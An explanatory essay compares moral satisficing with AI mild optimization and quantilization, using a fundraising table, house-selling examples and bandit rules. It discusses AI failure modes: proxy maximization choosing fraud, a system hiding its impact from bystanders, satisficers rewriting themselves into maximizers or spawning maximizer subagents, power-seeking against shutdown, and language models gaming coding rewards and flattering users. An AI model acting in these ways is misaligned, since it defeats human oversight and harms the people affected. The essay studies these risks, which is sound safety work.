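# Moral satisficing compared with mild optimization and quantilization in AI design

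## What do moral satisficing and mild optimization each propose?

Moral satisficing is the view that an act can be right even if a better one was available. Philosophers developed it in reaction to theories on which only the best available act is right. Mild optimization, or soft optimization, is a family of AI safety proposals for machines that pursue a goal without pushing it as far as possible. Both are alternatives to maximizing. The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) linked the two ideas in 2015, when it announced a paper by its research fellow Jessica Taylor on the quantilizer, a design that picks at random among an AI's better options instead of taking the top one. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes quantilization as "a formalization of the idea of 'satisficing'".

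If the quantilizer is a mathematical version of a satisficer, then what moral philosophers have learned from forty years of argument about "good enough" should bear on the design of machines, but if the similarity is only verbal, a defense of one doesn't support the other.

### Maximizing and its demands

Expected value is the usual way to score an action whose outcome is uncertain. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A fundraising letter that has a 1 in 10 chance of bringing in $200, and otherwise brings in nothing, has an expected value of $20. A maximizer is an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected score on its objective.

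Consequentialism is the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Maximizing consequentialism adds that an act is right only if no alternative open to the agent would have produced more good, with everyone's good counting equally. Consequentialists disagree about whether actual or expected consequences matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the case of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus has a freak accident and the teenager dies. Alice acted rightly if expected consequences matter, but wrongly if actual consequences do, though nobody could blame her. The expected version more closely resembles a machine that ranks actions by their predicted score.

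Most consequentialists offer maximization as a standard of rightness, not as a method for making decisions. An act can be the best available even if nobody has worked that out, and many consequentialists think people should not try to, since they would miscalculate too often. In an AI built as a maximizer, however, the standard is also the method, because the AI chooses by its objective.

Maximization is severe even as a standard, a criticism known as the demandingness objection. If a man's old shoes are serviceable but dirty, and the $100 for a new pair would save a life if he gave it to charity, then buying the shoes is wrong under this standard because giving does more good. Watching television is wrong if an evening at the food bank would do more good, and going to the food bank is wrong if delivering medical aid abroad would do more still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral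 Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* explains that the duty to give continues for as long as the next gift helps the recipient more than it hurts the giver, and by then the giver may be as badly off as the people he is helping. The theory leaves no room for supererogatory acts, which go beyond duty.

Some consequentialists accept that most of what most people do is wrong. Others try to soften this conclusion by arguing, for instance, that people do the most good close to home because they know their own families' needs best, although a well-off person can hardly doubt that $1,000 does more for the starving than for his own household. Satisficing consequentialism changes the theory itself by counting an act as right if it produces enough good, even if another act would produce more. The philosopher Michael Slote proposed it in 1984, using a word that Herbert Simon had applied to a way of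 searching. In *Satisficing*, a short encyclopedia entry, Turri compares giving five percent of one's income to famine relief with giving fifty. According to common sense, giving fifty percent is better, but giving five is not wrong. Turri thinks this commits common-sense morality to satisficing, because it permits people to do less good than they could.

It is less clear that the permission answers the complaint behind it, which is about how much morality makes the agent sacrifice. A threshold alone ignores sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a duty to do two thirds of the most good one can. A person under that duty may leave the last third undone even when doing it would only take pressing a different button. But if the most good they could do was to save six strangers by dying, they might have to die to save four. Some philosophers therefore drop the threshold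 and let people give their own interests more weight than an impartial view would. This permission, called an agent-centred prerogative, also allows less than the best, but only where the best would require some sacrifice from the agent.

### Proxy objectives and mild optimization

Mild optimization is meant to address the problem of incomplete objectives, not to spare the machine a sacrifice. AI designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give the system a proxy objective, a measurable goal that only approximates it, much as schools use test scores to measure education and governments use GDP to measure welfare. MIRI imagines a maximizer with the task of making money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. Its objective may measure money perfectly, but the crash is a hidden cost, a harm that the proxy objective does not count.

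Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general warning about such goals. Its original version says that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody puts pressure on them to control something. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Another view of quantilizers* restates the law for optimization as the claim that a metric can track what people want over its ordinary range but stop tracking it at the extremes. A paperclip factory that makes more paperclips is usually more useful to its owner, but one that makes an extremely high number is probably bad for the owner, because everything else the owner cares about has been sacrificed to make them.

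In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses a model from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell to ask when maximizing a proxy does actual harm. In the model, the world has several valuable features that draw on one limited pool of resources, and the proxy counts only some of these features. Any state that maximizes the proxy then has every uncounted feature at its lowest possible level. If an uncounted feature were above that level, the optimizer could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a counted feature. That would raise the proxy score, so the original state could not have been a maximum.

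Whether this leaves people worse off depends on where they began. Take two features, happiness x and beauty y, with true value x + y and a budget of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best world within this budget has about 3.32 of each, for a total of roughly 6.6. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends up with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. True value then falls from 6 to 4.25 if people started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if they started with 2 of each. So the theorem alone does not show that maximizing a proxy makes things worse than they were. To show that, Neth must also assume that some uncounted feature matters so much in the current world that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it entirely. That seems true of most situations in which anyone would deploy a powerful machine, though it is an assumption about the world rather than a mathematical result. The results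 also concern the long run, and a proxy may work well for some time before it fails. Neth adds that AI makes the problem more serious, because training applies so much optimization and a single system can act on a planetary scale. Language models already exploit flaws in how their coding work is rewarded, and flatter users because users like it.

Mild optimization is a remedy for objectives that still have undiscovered flaws after designers have tried to improve them. It limits optimization pressure, which is how strongly a selection process favors high-scoring actions over those the agent would have taken anyway. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) want a system that does "not try so hard" and achieves its goals pretty well, with pretty high probability, using plans that are clever but not maximally clever. Asked to cure Parkinson's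 disease, such a system might rent computers and search through possible remedies. It would not fill the world with robotic laboratories that run experiments very fast and wreck the biosphere, even if that plan scored higher. Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, gives a simpler example: an AI tasked with painting one car pink paints the car and stops, without trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

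A maximizer with an added penalty for side effects optimizes that penalty as hard as everything else in its objective. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that keeps its measured impact low by discreetly using every resource it has to stop bystanders from noticing it. Hard optimization is likely to find even a subtle flaw in the penalty. Arbital therefore treats mildness as a complement to a low-impact rule, with each covering for possible defects in the other.

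Weak systems are mild without being designed to be, because they are not capable of going to extremes. Engineers also deliberately limit optimization in small ways, such as stopping training early so that a model does not fit its training data too closely, or restricting how many moves ahead a chess program looks so that people can enjoy playing it. Taylor and colleagues regarded these as stopgaps. The mildness that comes from weakness disappears as systems improve, and in 2016 it was not yet clear how to measure optimization, let alone how to cap it.

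### Five ways to raise money

The quantilizer is an attempt at such a cap. It depends on a base distribution, which represents normal behavior as the probabilities with which a trusted source, such as a typical person, would take each action. In MIRI's example, an AI that is supposed to cure cancer could bring cancer rates down by spreading some other fatal illness. A faulty objective might score that plan highly, but hardly any human would choose it, so its base probability is tiny. The quantilizer uses both the score and the base distribution, so it is a compromise between a maximizer and a human.

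A small example lets us compare the designs numerically. A charity tells its AI to raise money, and the AI can choose from five plans. The base probabilities show how often a typical fundraiser would pick each plan. Money and harm are in the same unit, say thousands of dollars. The AI's objective counts only the money, and the AI cannot see the last two columns.

| Plan | Base probability | Money raised | Hidden cost | Net value |
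|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Standard letters | 0.50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B. Calls to past donors | 0.30 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| C. Matched-gift campaign | 0.15 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| D. Pressing reluctant donors | 0.0499 | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| E. Fraudulent appeal | 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 | −9,900 |

The maximizer chooses E because 100 is the largest number in the column it can access. The net result is 100 − 10,000 = −9,900. Nothing has malfunctioned. From A to D, plans that raise more money also do more good on balance, so someone who had seen only those four would call money raised an excellent measure of success, but the measure fails at E.

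Suppose instead that the AI imitates the typical fundraiser by drawing a plan from the base distribution. Expected money raised is 0.50 × 10 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.15 × 40 + 0.0499 × 60 + 0.0001 × 100, or about 20.0. Expected hidden cost is 0.0499 × 10 + 0.0001 × 10,000, or about 1.5, which leaves a net value of about 18.5. Two thirds of that expected cost comes from plan E, which the typical fundraiser would choose once in ten thousand times. *Another view of quantilizers* describes this pattern, in which an estimate can be nearly right on average across ordinary behavior but wildly wrong about an action that ordinary people almost never take.

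Imitation is fairly safe but not very useful. Plan C does no harm and brings in twice as much as imitation. A useful AI should do better than 18.5 while staying well away from E, and satisficing and quantilization both look like ways to build one. Whether they are the same method depends on three things.

A moral satisficer lowers the standard that an act must meet, so raising 40 might be enough even when raising 100 was possible. MIRI likewise describes satisficing as reaching some minimal threshold of expected utility. A quantilizer, however, works with a top fraction of the options, which is not obviously a standard.

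Moral satisficing permits an agent to settle for 40 but does not forbid it from taking 100, and Plan E passes any threshold that Plan C passes. Mild optimization, by contrast, is supposed to make the extreme plan unlikely.

Moral satisficing and mild optimization stop short of the best option for different reasons. The man with the dirty shoes can accept that his $100 would do more good at the charity, but he doubts that morality can require him to give it. The designers of the fundraising AI don't object to doing the most good. They stop short because they doubt that the highest-scoring plan does it.

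## Does settling for good enough mean searching less or asking for less?

People who settle for good enough may have stopped looking before they found anything better, or they may know of something better and turn it down. "Satisficing" covers both. Simon was interested in people who stop looking, and Slote in people who turn down something better. An agent can do either without the other, so a machine that does one won't necessarily have the safety properties of a machine that does the other.

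### Simon's stopping rule

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon describes a man selling his house. The man regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. Psychologists call this boundary an aspiration level. If buyers come one at a time and he has to accept or reject each offer before he sees the next, he sells to the first buyer who meets his level. He would refuse a first offer of $14,000 and take a second of $16,000, without finding out whether a third buyer would have paid $25,000.

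The minimum a searcher will accept rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A seller who has had no offer above $13,000 for two months may lower his minimum to $13,000, or he could keep it and look for buyers in another town. Simon thought that the more persistent an organism is, the more it responds to failure by widening its search instead of lowering its minimum.

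Used-car dealers price their stock in much this way. Nearly all the dealers in one German-led study started with a high price and cut it at fixed intervals until the car sold, according to *Satisficing: Integrating Two Traditions*, a survey of more than sixty years of research (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022). Two almost identical cars on the same lot can therefore have different prices if one has been there longer.

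Economists assumed that a rational agent knew the available options, could put a value on every outcome, and could calculate which option was best. Simon proposed the model because he doubted that anyone could do this, and he saw no evidence that people make such calculations in choices of any complexity. In the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10^24 ways. Instead of examining them all, a player can look for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, then check whether the opponent has a reply that spoils it. When Simon tried this on two positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each. A player who finds a forced mate plays it without looking for another, because another would not improve the result.

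A house seller does better with $25,000 than with $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. Simon considered this objection to rating offers only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. One of his answers was that a two-valued scale may be a fair approximation when extra money soon stops mattering much to the seller. Another was that the seller may never have both offers in front of him at once. If several acceptable offers arrive on the same day, the seller in Simon's appendix takes the highest. Simon wrote in 1959 that a firm with several options at or above its aspiration level will choose the best of those it knows about. His aspiration level is therefore a rule for when to stop looking, and the seller still prefers more money to less.

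### When is it rational to stop early?

A seller who knows what offers to expect, and what it costs to wait for them, can calculate the best level. Suppose offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and seeing each one costs 0.02. With a level of 0.8, one offer in five is high enough, so the seller sees five on average and pays 0.10. The offer he accepts lies between 0.8 and 1, so it averages 0.9 and leaves him with 0.80. A level of 0.9 would take ten offers on average and leave him with 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, while a level of 0.7 would leave him with about 0.78. In general, a level r gives him (1 + r)/2 − 0.02/(1 − r), which is highest at r = 0.8. So a maximizer who counts the cost of search would use the same stopping rule.

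In his appendix, Simon derived the general principle that the lowest price a seller should accept on any day is the amount he can expect to get if he refuses that day's offer and then carries on as well as possible. Suppose looking is free, one offer comes each day, and the house must be sold within three days. The seller works backward from day three, when he has to take whatever comes. That offer is worth 0.5 on average, so on day two he should accept anything above 0.5. Following that plan yields 0.625 on average, so on day one he should accept anything above that. But Simon pointed out that this calculation requires almost complete information about future offers. A seller without it starts high, watches what comes in and adjusts, "without ever making probability calculations".

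Artinger and colleagues conclude that whether satisficing is rational depends on how much the agent knows. They use "risk" for situations where the agent knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Under risk, if there is nothing to search for, satisficing is worse than optimizing because it ignores information the agent already has. If searching takes time or other resources, an aspiration level helps the agent balance them against the benefit of searching.

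Even someone who wants only the best can use a stopping rule. In the secretary problem, an employer wants to hire the best of a group of candidates, but sees them in random order and has to hire or reject each on the spot. The best strategy is to reject the first 37 percent and then hire the first candidate who is better than all of those.

Artinger and colleagues think satisficing is more useful when nobody can list everything that might happen, or when a problem is too large to solve. A complicated model has many quantities to estimate from limited data, so it can fit accidents of the sample as well as real patterns. A simple rule has fewer quantities to estimate, which makes it less prone to this error. One such rule predicts that customers will buy again if their last purchase was recent enough, and that they won't otherwise. Across 60 datasets, it predicted better than logistic regression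 and random forests, a machine learning method that combines many decision trees.

That is good evidence for simple rules, but weaker evidence for stopping early when choosing what to do. The customer rule makes predictions, and Artinger and colleagues say researchers tested these heuristics on prediction-type problems for convenience. The advantage also depends on the amount of data. In a comparison across 63 datasets, heuristics did well with little training data but lost their lead as the samples grew.

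Search costs can shrink too. If the house-seller's cost per offer falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, his best level rises from 0.8 to 0.98, and he sees fifty offers on average instead of five. If looking costs nothing and he can wait forever, no level below 1 is high enough. Simon's reasons for stopping apply to an agent that finds it hard to know or calculate more.

### Slote's reasons for stopping

Slote (1985) wanted to show that a person could reasonably settle for less without any of these difficulties. In his two lectures, *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue*, the house-seller has modest needs and is content with a good price. The usual explanations for his behavior don't apply, because he isn't afraid of losing the sale, doesn't think a better price would be too much trouble, and isn't so rich that the money is meaningless to him.

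Slote then describes a case where the seller loses nothing by waiting. The seller's agent receives a firm offer in the satisfactory range and tells the buyer, who is in no hurry, that a reply may take three or four days. The agent advises the seller to wait and see whether a better offer comes in, since the first will still stand, but the seller accepts immediately. He would have done better on average by waiting, so the burden of searching further can't explain his choice.

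Slote says in a footnote that even a moderate seller with firm offers of $80,000 and $90,000 may well take the $90,000. Striving for the extra $10,000 might be a kind of "grubbing", but accepting it when it is offered is not. The house-seller turns down only a chance of something better, so the example supports a weaker claim than the one Slote set out to defend.

Slote's clearer examples involve no search. An office worker who is neither hungry nor full has a refrigerator of free snacks next to his desk. He would enjoy one and isn't on a diet, but he doesn't take one. A critic could say that a snack he doesn't want is no real benefit to him, so Slote adds an example with more at stake. The hero of a fairy tale gets one wish and asks for enough money to keep his family comfortable for life. He knows he would be better off with more, and he could have it by asking. Slote thinks readers don't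 find the hero irrational.

In *Satisficing and Maximizing*, an essay collection he edited, Byron uses two wine examples to show the difference between searching less and asking for less. Someone looking for a bottle to serve with dinner stops at the first suitable one, in line with Simon's rule. Someone else has a Zinfandel and a Shiraz at home, prefers the Zinfandel, and opens the Shiraz because it is good enough. Byron finds the second choice puzzling, since the preference for Zinfandel presumably already reflects every reason the drinker has.

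The philosopher Philip Pettit raised a similar objection against Slote. The man with the wish has a reason to choose moderate wealth, because it is good to have, but he has no reason to choose it *over* great wealth. Slote replies that rational people often choose without such a reason. Arthur Balfour, the British politician, is supposed to have spent twenty minutes looking for a reason to go up the left-hand staircase to a party instead of the right-hand one. But neither staircase was better, so the story doesn't show that it can be rational to take the worse of two options. Slote's stronger reply is that, for a moderate person, the fact that great wealth is far more than he needs is a reason to turn it down. Anyone who already thinks moderation is sensible will probably accept this, though a maximizer has no reason to.

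In his 1984 paper on satisficing consequentialism, Slote extends the idea from choices about a person's own good to moral choices. In his example, a family's car breaks down outside a motel, and they can't afford a room. The manager goes down the list of rooms until she finds one that suits them and gives it to them for free, without checking whether a better one is vacant. Slote thinks she has done enough.

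Told this way, the story could be about Simon's stopping rule, since the manager takes the first room that is good enough. To test whether morality permits doing less, we have to suppose that she knows a nicer room is empty and could offer it without any sacrifice, but gives the family the plainer one anyway. In the lectures, Slote says that ordinary morality doesn't always condemn people for doing less good for others than they could, even if doing more would require no additional sacrifice. His satisficing consequentialism builds on this.

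Few philosophers have followed him. Slater reports in *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy* that the theory has been unpopular for more than twenty years because it permits people to do less good for no reason. Some later defenders therefore make the permission depend on how much the best act would demand of the agent. Stopping a search early is much less controversial. The philosopher Tucker describes a consensus that people who don't know all their options may take the best one they know of, as long as it is good enough.

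### The same level with and without a full search

If offers again range from 0 to 1 and the level is 0.8, an agent that follows the stopping rule sees five offers on average and accepts one worth about 0.9. Its chance of accepting an offer above 0.999 is only 1 in 200, because it takes the first offer above 0.8 and few of those are that high.

Now suppose that an agent reads all 1,000 offers before it applies the level. About 200 of them pass, and the highest is probably close to 0.999. The rule "take any offer of at least 0.8" permits all 200. If the agent picks one of them at random, it gets 0.9 on average, the same as with random search. This similarity becomes important with the quantilizer. But the rule doesn't require a random choice, so the agent can also take the highest offer, just as a maximizer would.

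An agent can also limit its search without an aspiration level. If it reads five offers and takes the highest, it gets 5/6, or about 0.83, on average. The stopping rule does better, yielding 0.9 for the same average number of offers, because the agent searches longer when the early offers are poor.

The table combines the two features. Here, an agent has lowered its standard if it is willing to take less than the best option it knows of, or to pass up a better prospect that it could pursue without giving anything up.

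| | Full search | Limited search |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard not lowered** | Reads all 1,000 offers and takes the highest | Takes the first offer of at least 0.8 because seeing each further offer costs 0.02 |
| **Standard lowered** | Reads all 1,000 offers and takes any one of the 200 or so that reach 0.8 | Takes the first offer of at least 0.8 although seeing more would be free |

Slote's fairy-tale hero belongs in the bottom left cell, since he already knows he could have more. Slote's house-seller belongs in the bottom right. Simon's seller belongs in the top right, although he usually can't calculate the cost of waiting as exactly as the table suggests.

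The two agents with limited search see the same number of offers and sell at the same prices, so nobody could use their sales records to tell them apart. If search became free for both, the agent that was saving money would keep looking, while the contented one would still stop at 0.8.

### Learning rules with a target range

In these examples the agent can see what an offer is worth, but often it has to learn this by trying things. Computer scientists study such choices as bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a reward, and learns the average reward of each option. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) analyzes a rule for bandit problems that targets a satisfactory range, with the agent behaving differently once it has reached that range. Similarly, some animals tend to prefer variable food sources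 when they expect to get less food than they need, and reliable ones when they expect to get enough.

The rule multiplies each option's share of past trials by its average payoff minus the aspiration level, and the agent picks the option with the highest score. Suppose the aspiration level is 0.8 and the agent has made 100 trials. It tried option A 60 times, averaging 0.85, and option B 10 times, averaging 0.95. It spent the other trials on an option that pays badly. A scores 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.030 and B scores 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015, so the agent stays with A even though B has paid more on average.

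If the averages had been 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B, both would be below the level. The scores would be 0.60 × (−0.10) = −0.06 for A and 0.10 × (−0.20) = −0.02 for B. The agent would now choose B, even though its average is lower, because it has hardly tried B. The same formula makes the agent explore while dissatisfied and stick with what it knows once satisfied.

An agent that stays with A in the first case seems to have lowered its standard as well as limited its search. It could also be acting cautiously, because ten trials are weak evidence that B is better. But a cautious maximizer would eventually test B more, while this agent has no incentive to do so as long as A's results remain good enough.

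In 2022, Michel and colleagues proposed a simpler algorithm that limits the search but leaves the standard unchanged. After trying every option once, the agent plays the option with the *highest* average payoff so far if that average reaches the threshold, and otherwise picks at random. It would choose B in the first case above. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) shows that if payoffs don't change over time and at least one option's true average payoff is above the threshold, the agent's expected total shortfall below the threshold stays under a fixed limit, however long it plays. The limit is larger when options lie close to the threshold, because the agent needs more trials to learn which ones are good enough. Halving the distance between the good option and the threshold makes the corresponding term in the limit four times as large.

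How much these agents search depends on how high the level is. Shinriki and colleagues point out that if the level lies between the true averages of the best and second-best options, only the best option is good enough, so satisficing becomes the same as optimizing. If the level is higher than any option can reach, their agent never stops exploring. In their simulations, the agent lost less when it could adjust the level in response to its results, much as Simon's house-seller lowers the price when no buyer will meet it.

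## Does a lower standard make an AI optimize less?

An AI with an easy goal can still put enormous effort into it. The two obvious ways to lower the standard are to cap the objective, so that results beyond some level don't raise the score, or to keep the objective and let the AI take any action that scores above an acceptability threshold. Neither limits optimization pressure, because an AI with a capped objective still maximizes that objective, and an AI with a threshold is still allowed to pick the highest-scoring action.

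### Capping the objective

Arbital uses the task of painting one car pink as an example of both a modest task and how a cap on utility fails. Suppose the AI's utility, the number its objective gives to an outcome, is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. More pink cars would add no utility, but the AI still has a reason to go on after painting the first, because it can never be quite sure that it has succeeded. The paint may not have stuck, or its camera may be faulty. Its expected utility is its probability of success, and a maximizer picks the plan with the highest expected utility, however small the difference. It would therefore choose a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success over one with a 0.999 chance.

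The AI could repaint the car, install more cameras, or paint other cars in case something happens to this one. It will use all the energy it can get if every plan has a slightly more reliable alternative that uses a little more energy. A computer that rounds its estimates will at some point treat two plans as equally good, but rounding would be a poor safeguard.

Alexander Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, retells a similar story from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An AI tasked with proving a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computers to improve its chances. Finding a proof is as limited a goal as painting a car. The AI may even predict that people will object, but its goal doesn't take their objections into account.

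Penalizing the AI for using resources would make it stop adding precautions. Suppose each extra precaution cuts the chance of failure to a tenth and incurs a penalty of 0.0005 of utility. Raising the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.9999 gains 0.0009, which is more than the penalty. The next precaution gains only 0.00009, so the AI leaves it out. The house-seller who pays for each offer he sees makes the same calculation. This works for any drawback the designers included, but if they left out harm to the neighbors, the AI would still favor a precaution that uses little energy and harms them.

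In the fundraising example, a cap of 40 would make plans C, D and E equally good if each raised exactly the amount in the table. But the amount a real campaign raises varies. A matched-gift campaign that averages 40 will sometimes raise less, while a fraudulent appeal that averages 100 will hardly ever raise less than 40. The fraudulent appeal therefore scores highest under the cap, because it is the least likely to fall short.

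### Accepting anything above a threshold

Under the other approach, the AI may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least, say, 0.95. An AI that paints the car, checks it once and stops meets this standard, but so does one that covers the planet with pink cars to reach 0.99999999. Unlike a capped objective, this rule permits mild plans, but it also permits extreme ones.

A threshold of 40 for the fundraising AI allows plans C and D, but also E, the maximizer's choice. Lowering it to 20 adds B, and lowering it to 10 adds A. Raising it to 50 removes C, and raising it to 70 leaves only E. Any threshold that at least one plan meets also allows the highest-scoring plan. The threshold guarantees a minimum amount of money, but the worst permitted result is the maximizer's −9,900 at every setting.

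What such an AI does depends on the rest of its program, including how it chooses among acceptable plans. If it looked through the plans starting with the ones people use most often, and took the first that raised at least 40, it would take C. The search order would then protect the donors, partly because the threshold happened to be no higher than 40.

Programmers can also add optimization without noticing. According to Arbital, at many steps in an AI's reasoning, taking the highest-ranking solution is as easy as taking a random good one. For example, a maximizing subroutine might produce the only plan that the AI then checks against a modest threshold.

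### Satisficers that rewrite themselves

The threshold is weaker still if the AI can change its own program. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong (2011) imagines a satisficer (an AI design with a threshold of this kind) that gets its utility from paperclips and has a target of nine. It meets this target once it is 90 percent sure that it has built ten paperclips, because its expected utility is then 0.9 × 10 = 9.

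If this AI's strategy for reaching its target is complicated, it may be easier for the AI to turn itself into a maximizer and leave the strategy to the maximizer. Unless other agents punish maximizers for being maximizers, the switch can't reduce the expected number of paperclips, because a satisficer sometimes makes a worse decision than a maximizer would. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless their programmers manage to ban every way of making this switch.

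Such a ban would be hard to write. Instead of changing itself, the AI could build a separate maximizer, which might keep running after the satisficer had what it needed. In the fundraising example, this would be a sixth plan, F, which hands the job to a maximizer. The maximizer would choose E and raise 100, so F passes a threshold of 40. A rule against building optimizers would also need to define them, and a broad definition could include even a thermostat, since it pushes a room toward a particular temperature.

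In his title, Armstrong says that satisficers *want* to become maximizers, but his argument shows only that their rule allows it. A satisficer that already expects to reach nine paperclips satisfies its rule whether or not it becomes a maximizer. One reply to the post describes a case in which it has to become one.

Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because nine meets her target. She can therefore expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5 paperclips, which is below her target. A maximizer would hold out for the ten and could expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. That meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the toss.

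The case assumes that Sally takes the first acceptable prize, as Simon's house-seller does. Her threshold would also allow her to refuse the nine, since the ten is acceptable too. If she chose between them by tossing another coin, her expected prize would be 8.75, still below the target of nine. She would reach the target only if she firmly committed to taking the ten.

The example also works only if the target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9. With a target of 8, Sally would not need to switch. So with a lower standard, a satisficer must maximize in fewer situations, though maximizing is still permissible in the rest.

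Another commenter pointed out that Sally could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a complete strategy in advance instead of deciding move by move. Before the toss, she could decide to refuse the nine. She would then behave exactly as a maximizer would on this show, which is not reassuring. But when several strategies meet her target, she can still choose a less extreme one.

### Does the argument depend on the definition?

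Some readers objected that Armstrong had defined the satisficer badly. They said its utility keeps rising with every paperclip, and the target is an outside restriction that the AI has every reason to remove. One compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible but lives under laws he can switch off. If the limit were part of the utility function, so that ten paperclips were worth no more than nine, Sally would expect 8.5 either way and have no reason to change.

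The two definitions also treat gambles differently. A 1 in 10^100 chance of 10^101 paperclips has an expected value of ten paperclips, so it meets an expected-value target of nine, even though it will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent that gives no value to paperclips beyond the ninth would reject this gamble, which is closer to what most people mean by being satisfied with nine.

Armstrong replied that an agent with the limit inside its utility function is already a maximizer with a bounded utility, so it has the pink-car problem from the start. Another commenter suggested penalizing the agent for making more than nine, but that would reward it for ever more elaborate ways of checking that it had made exactly nine. Armstrong and his main critic eventually agreed that they had been arguing about words. One kind of satisficer tends to become a maximizer and the other already is one,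 so a designer who switches from the first kind to the second exchanges one problem for another.

A satisficer that can become a maximizer lacks what Arbital calls reflective stability. An agent is reflectively consistent if its rule lets it approve a successor that follows the same rule, and reflectively stable if its rule lets it approve only such successors. A paperclip maximizer is normally stable, because a successor with some other goal would probably make fewer paperclips. Such a satisficer is consistent but not stable, because it can approve either another satisficer or a maximizer.

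Sally's case is worse because her own rule forbids her to stay a satisficer. Arbital suggests that a quantilizer would be less likely than a satisficer to turn itself into a maximizer, which would be an advantage over any bare threshold.

### Adding an upper limit

*Agents that don’t become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2017) later described an agent that generally doesn't turn into a maximizer. The agent has to keep its expected utility inside a range, for example between 4 and 6. Its possible actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. Chance removes one, and the agent chooses between the other two. A maximizer would get 10 in two of the three cases and 5 in the other, an average of about 8.3, which is above the range. Choosing at random gives an average of 5, which is inside it.

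An upper limit can therefore exclude maximizing, which no lower limit can, but it also leads to strange behavior. If the agent has to fix its choices before it knows which action will disappear, no consistent ranking of the three actions keeps the average between 4 and 6. The agent can randomize, or it can choose in a circle, taking 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. It may also have a reason to avoid learning things. In the discussion below the post, Armstrong gives the example of an agent that must keep its confidence in some claim between 0.4 and 0.6, and so does well not to watch a videotape that would settle the matter. He adds that such an agent is highly unstable and will usually change itself into something else, though not into a maximizer.

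For the fundraising AI, a range of 40 to 60 allows C and D but excludes E, which is an improvement on the threshold. But the limits apply to expected money, so the AI can stay within them and still have a chance of carrying out E. If it tosses a coin and carries out E on heads and A on tails, it can expect to raise ½ × 100 + ½ × 10 = 55, which is within the range, but the expected net value is −4,945. Armstrong says the design's flaw is that it doesn't exclude a mixture of an extreme plan and an inefficient one. He told a reader that in this respect it "isn't really any better" than the satisficer.

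### Would a satisficer seek power?

A maximizing AI might gather resources and resist shutdown because both are useful for most goals. Lowering its standard might not remove this tendency. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a theorem about power-seeking that covers satisficers as well as maximizers.

They illustrate this with Pac-Man, who can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, two for each value that death can have. The satisficer in this example picks at random among all outcomes worth at least 3.

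| Utility of death | Maximizer's chance of survival | Satisficer's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The maximizer survives under four of the six assignments and dies under the other two. The satisficer is more likely to survive than to die under two of the six, and has an even chance under the other four.

The theorem applies to any decision procedure that is retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as the utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that *n* rearrangements each turn every setting that makes the procedure favor set A into one that makes it favor set B, and that the resulting settings are all different. Then, among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least *n* times as many favor B as favor A, because each setting that favors A comes with *n* of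 its own that favor B. In the Pac-Man case, A is death, B is the two fruits, and *n* is 2, because death can swap utilities with the cherry or with the apple.

Turner and Tadepalli show that every procedure that looks only at the expected utilities of its options behaves this way, as long as the larger set contains *n* rearranged copies of the smaller. This includes procedures that *minimize* utility. In the Pac-Man example, all such procedures have an average survival chance of two in three, the same as picking one of the three outcomes at random. The result depends on the number of outcomes on each side, not on how hard the agent optimizes.

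In the paper's title, "tend to" refers to a count of possible settings, not the probability that a particular AI will do something. An agent "seeks power" if it moves to states from which it could do well on a wide range of objectives, usually by keeping its options open. In Pac-Man, for example, an agent does this by staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli suspect that advanced training methods will produce agents that take power from people, but they call this speculation. They also say their results don't apply to an AI whose decisions aren't retargetable, such as one that always does the same thing.

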